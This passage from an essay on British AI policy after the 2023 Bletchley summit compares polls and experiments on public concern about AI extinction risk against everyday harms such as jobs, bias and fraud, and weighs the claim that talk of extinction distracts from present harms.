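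A better answer for the critics was that if everyday harms belonged in domestic policy, the government needed a domestic policy that dealt with them. Its white paper of March 2023 had proposed no new AI law and left the task to existing regulators. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That worry is reasonable for frontier models, but much less so for software that sifts job applications, which employers had been using for years. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic’* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said that frontier AI should not become an excuse for failing to regulate well-established harms.

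The groups writing for the AI Fringe complained that the only relevant bill before Parliament, on data protection, would loosen controls on companies' use of data for AI. Existing equality and data protection laws still covered much of what the critics described. But the government's division of labour is a defence only to the extent that someone addresses the risks the summit left out.

### British policy after Bletchley

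A week after the summit, ministers promised to underpin international agreements with a "robust domestic regulatory framework" and to set out their next steps by the end of 2023. They published those steps in February 2024 and again proposed no immediate legislation. By then, the summit had produced no binding rules even on frontier risk, its narrow focus, and people worried about that risk were also losing patience. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), 25 leading AI scientists said that governments had made too little progress in the six months since Bletchley.

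Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Even this plan, which has not become law, covered frontier AI, not the systems discussed in the open letter.

The AI Safety Institute changed more quickly. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its mission as minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", but its original remit also covered bias and misinformation. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fraud is an everyday harm that the 2023 survey had left off its lists. But the government had given up the part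 of the remit that went furthest to meet the critics, who had asked for a wider institute.

The complaint that the public lacks influence has also persisted. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. It cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI.

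## What polls and experiments on extinction risk found

Five days before the Bletchley summit, the government published a poll on the risks that the two institutes had left out of their survey. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries, including 1,090 in the UK, between 9 and 13 October 2023. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, more than half of respondents in nearly every country were worried that people would use AI for cyberattacks or to help design biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of AI. Campaigners for an AI safety treaty slightly overstated these results when they claimed a majority in every country.

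Deltapoll also asked respondents whether they agreed with the experts' sentence on extinction, quoted almost word for word. Agreement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 47% of Germans and 31% of South Koreans took neither side. The agree-or-disagree wording probably raised agreement, and respondents could call extinction a priority "alongside" other dangers without saying what should matter less.

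In the UK, 76% of respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, and 62% supported a government-backed institute to do this. Both ideas were among the main results of the summit a few days later.

PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reports a Savanta poll of 2,060 people, commissioned by the website, in which 76% thought it important that the UK host the summit. But 55% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, compared with 19% who thought this of charities and civil society groups. Many people evidently supported the summit while sharing one of the main complaints in the open letter against it.

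Savanta also asked about specific risks. It found that 73% of people were worried about crime and online safety and 70% about job prospects, while fewer were worried about bias, global inequality or harm to elections. These risks closely match the official description of the summit's round table on society. Savanta's list omitted biological weapons and loss of control, as did the institutes' survey.

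Savanta showed respondents six areas of possible harm listed in the government's white paper, including human rights, fairness, privacy and national security, and asked which was most important to discuss with other countries at the summit. National security got 31%. PoliticsHome gave no figures for the other five, presumably because national security came first. The result is awkward for the critics because the Ada Lovelace Institute used national security as its example of a subject where policymakers might be out of step with the public. People can, without contradiction, want ministers to discuss security with foreign governments and deal with hiring software at home. Officials proposed roughly that division of labour.

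### What comes to mind first

Extinction looks much less prominent when pollsters ask people what they think of first. In the week of the summit, 18% of Britons told YouGov that their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported these figures alongside the TUC's warning to Sunak about "here and now" threats to jobs. The results had barely changed since May, despite a summer of headlines about extinction.

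Since 2016, YouGov has also asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. The question stayed the same, so this is a real rise. The February 2022 result suggests that few people saw AI as a leading threat to human survival when the institutes began their first survey nine months later. A question about extinction in that survey would probably have produced a similar result.

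Even in 2023, AI came far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Yet 64% of people told YouGov that the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year. These views are compatible, because people can want to prepare for a threat they consider unlikely.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that does polling and policy analysis, asked British adults an unprompted question: which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? Its *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates that 9% of the public would mention AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%.

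The sample was 1,452 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and was weighted to resemble the population. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

Rethink Priorities compared the 9% of its respondents who named AI without a list with the 17% who picked it from YouGov's list. Most of its respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's gave about two on average, so Rethink Priorities' percentages should have been higher. Its figure for climate change was 20 points higher, but its figure for AI was lower, which suggests that people are more likely to choose AI when they see it on a list. According to Rethink Priorities, people may not think of AI until someone suggests it, or they may think of it but fear looking silly.

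The 9% figure is easy to misuse because respondents had to name causes of human extinction whether or not they expected it to happen, and they did not say how likely each cause was. Someone who listed climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic might still have ranked AI fourth.

### How both sides can quote a true figure

The table shows how much the results vary with the question asked. The figures are for Britain or the UK, except in the second-to-last row, which gives the range across nine countries.

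| Source | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | To name three likely causes of extinction, without a list | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, 2023 | To pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 17% picked AI |
| YouGov, summit week | What they think of first when AI comes up | 18% said humanity's survival |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, October 2023 | Whether reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 40% to 56% agreed |
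| YouGov, 2023 | Whether the government should plan for threats from robots and AI | 64% said yes |

Deltapoll asked people in nine countries whether they agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, and about half did. YouGov measured what was on people's minds and found that fewer than one in five Britons thought of extinction first. In November 2023, a minister could accurately have cited the first result and a trade unionist the second, but neither pollster had asked which risk the summit should deal with first, which was the point in dispute.

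*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on public attitudes, mainly from North America and Europe, and concluded that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame their questions, whom they sample and when they ask. It also found too few good studies that repeat the same questions over time.

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that questions about concern can be ambiguous. "How concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" may be meant to measure how worried people are, given how likely they think extinction is. But some respondents may take it to mean how bad extinction would be, in which case almost anyone would have to answer "very".

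Some changes of wording make little difference, however. In the United States, YouGov rewrote a question of this type to remove the assumption that AI could end humanity, and dropped a preceding question about a pause in AI development. The results were almost identical to the first version's, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. One in ten thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. Differences in what pollsters were measuring therefore explain the spread in the table better than loaded wording does.

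### Polls in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned, while 20% were not concerned. The 75% is not comparable with the 18% from summit week, because the earlier figure measured salience and this one measured stated concern. "A threat to humanity" is also vaguer than extinction, and some respondents may have had mass unemployment or the collapse of trust in mind.

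The clearest recent change in opinion on extinction was among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of them were concerned about this in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%). British opinion may not have changed in the same way.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the official statistics agency, provides good British evidence on everyday harms. In June 2026 it surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over, from a random sample of households that had taken part in its earlier surveys. The ONS (2026) asked how AI could harm respondents' own lives. Most chose difficulty telling whether news or information is fake (81%), use of their personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%). Almost half of people under 50 thought AI could put their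 job at risk. Only 7% of all adults expected no negative effect.

These figures are higher than most of those for extinction, but they come from a question about people's own lives. Someone answering it might reasonably leave out a danger to the whole species, or a terrorist attack on the other side of the world. The results are strong evidence that many people worry about everyday harms, but only weak evidence that they worry about those harms most.

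The ONS has also repeated a broader question since November 2023, the month of the summit. The share of adults who think AI has more risks than benefits was 26% then, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The question is comparable over time, apart from small changes to the definition of AI that respondents read first, so the public has clearly become warier. The results do not show which risks caused the change, but jobs may be part of the reason. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created.

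### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Many of the summit's critics argued that talk of extinction does damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal *Nature*, who wrote in June 2023 that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay from late 2023, collects similar statements, including a warning from Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

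Attention is limited, so interest in extinction could plausibly draw attention away from other AI risks. But it could instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more alert to AI's dangers in general. Which of these happens is a factual question, and the answer may differ for newspaper readers, campaigners and ministers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

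One group of participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened.

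The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. The 0.12-point rise was too small to distinguish reliably from chance once the researchers had allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

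One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was a slight rise of 0.11 points. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. The samples matter for the British dispute, though, because only the second experiment had British participants, and the third, which was larger, was entirely American.

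In all groups of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about immediate harms, which goes a little beyond what they measured. Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally for impact, and they might still want a government to work on existential risks even if they think them less likely.

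The experiments show less than some readers have claimed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants saw a few headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show the effect of months of news coverage.

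Readers in the experiments also rated each risk separately, so they could give two risks nine out of ten each. Ministers have to divide limited time and money between risks. Buolamwini's warning was about resources and legislation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords, too, was concerned with policymakers, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract them. Experiments on readers' opinions cannot settle whether concern about extinction diverts policymakers' attention and resources from other risks.

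### What moves people to act

People may believe in a risk without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages about AI most likely to make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each, and saw every message about three times on average. They had to choose between messages, so they could not call all of them important.

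Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This held across nearly all the groups the researchers examined, although existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that the summit's two main subjects, misuse and loss of control, may not appeal equally to the public.

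The method yields only relative scores, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message on a screen is also easier than writing to a politician. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a theme, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and wanted to find out how to build public pressure. But they take existential risk seriously themselves, so the result was not the most favourable one for their cause.

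The two studies' findings are compatible, because headlines about extinction can make people think it more plausible without making it the issue they would campaign about. If that holds in Britain, critics had less reason to fear that extinction would displace jobs and children's safety in the public's mind, and those who worry about extinction cannot count on the public to demand action on it.

### Money and official attention

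The evidence on money and officials' time is thinner. *Attention on existential risk from AI* looked at several indicators in the months after the experts' statement. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to those worried about existential risk than to their critics. American grants showed little sign that funding for work on other AI harms was shrinking. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

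When Google search interest in existential risk rose, searches for copyright issues fell somewhat, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose, and most other topics showed no clear effect. The author admitted that the statistical model behind these estimates was probably wrong, because other events could have driven both kinds of search. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so late 2023 was too early to detect a slow shift in their priorities.

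The Bletchley summit was the indicator that best fitted the critics' claim that existential risk crowds out attention to everyday harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI* counts three of the summit's four round tables on risk as related to existential risk, and accepts this as some evidence of crowding out. But its author agrees with the government that global dangers suit an international meeting. To show that everyday harms received less attention as a result, critics would need to measure the officials, money and parliamentary time devoted to those harms before and after 2023, and compare this with what they would otherwise have received.

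Ministers dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's remit in 2025 to concentrate on security, so the decision is poor evidence that fear of extinction displaced work on bias.
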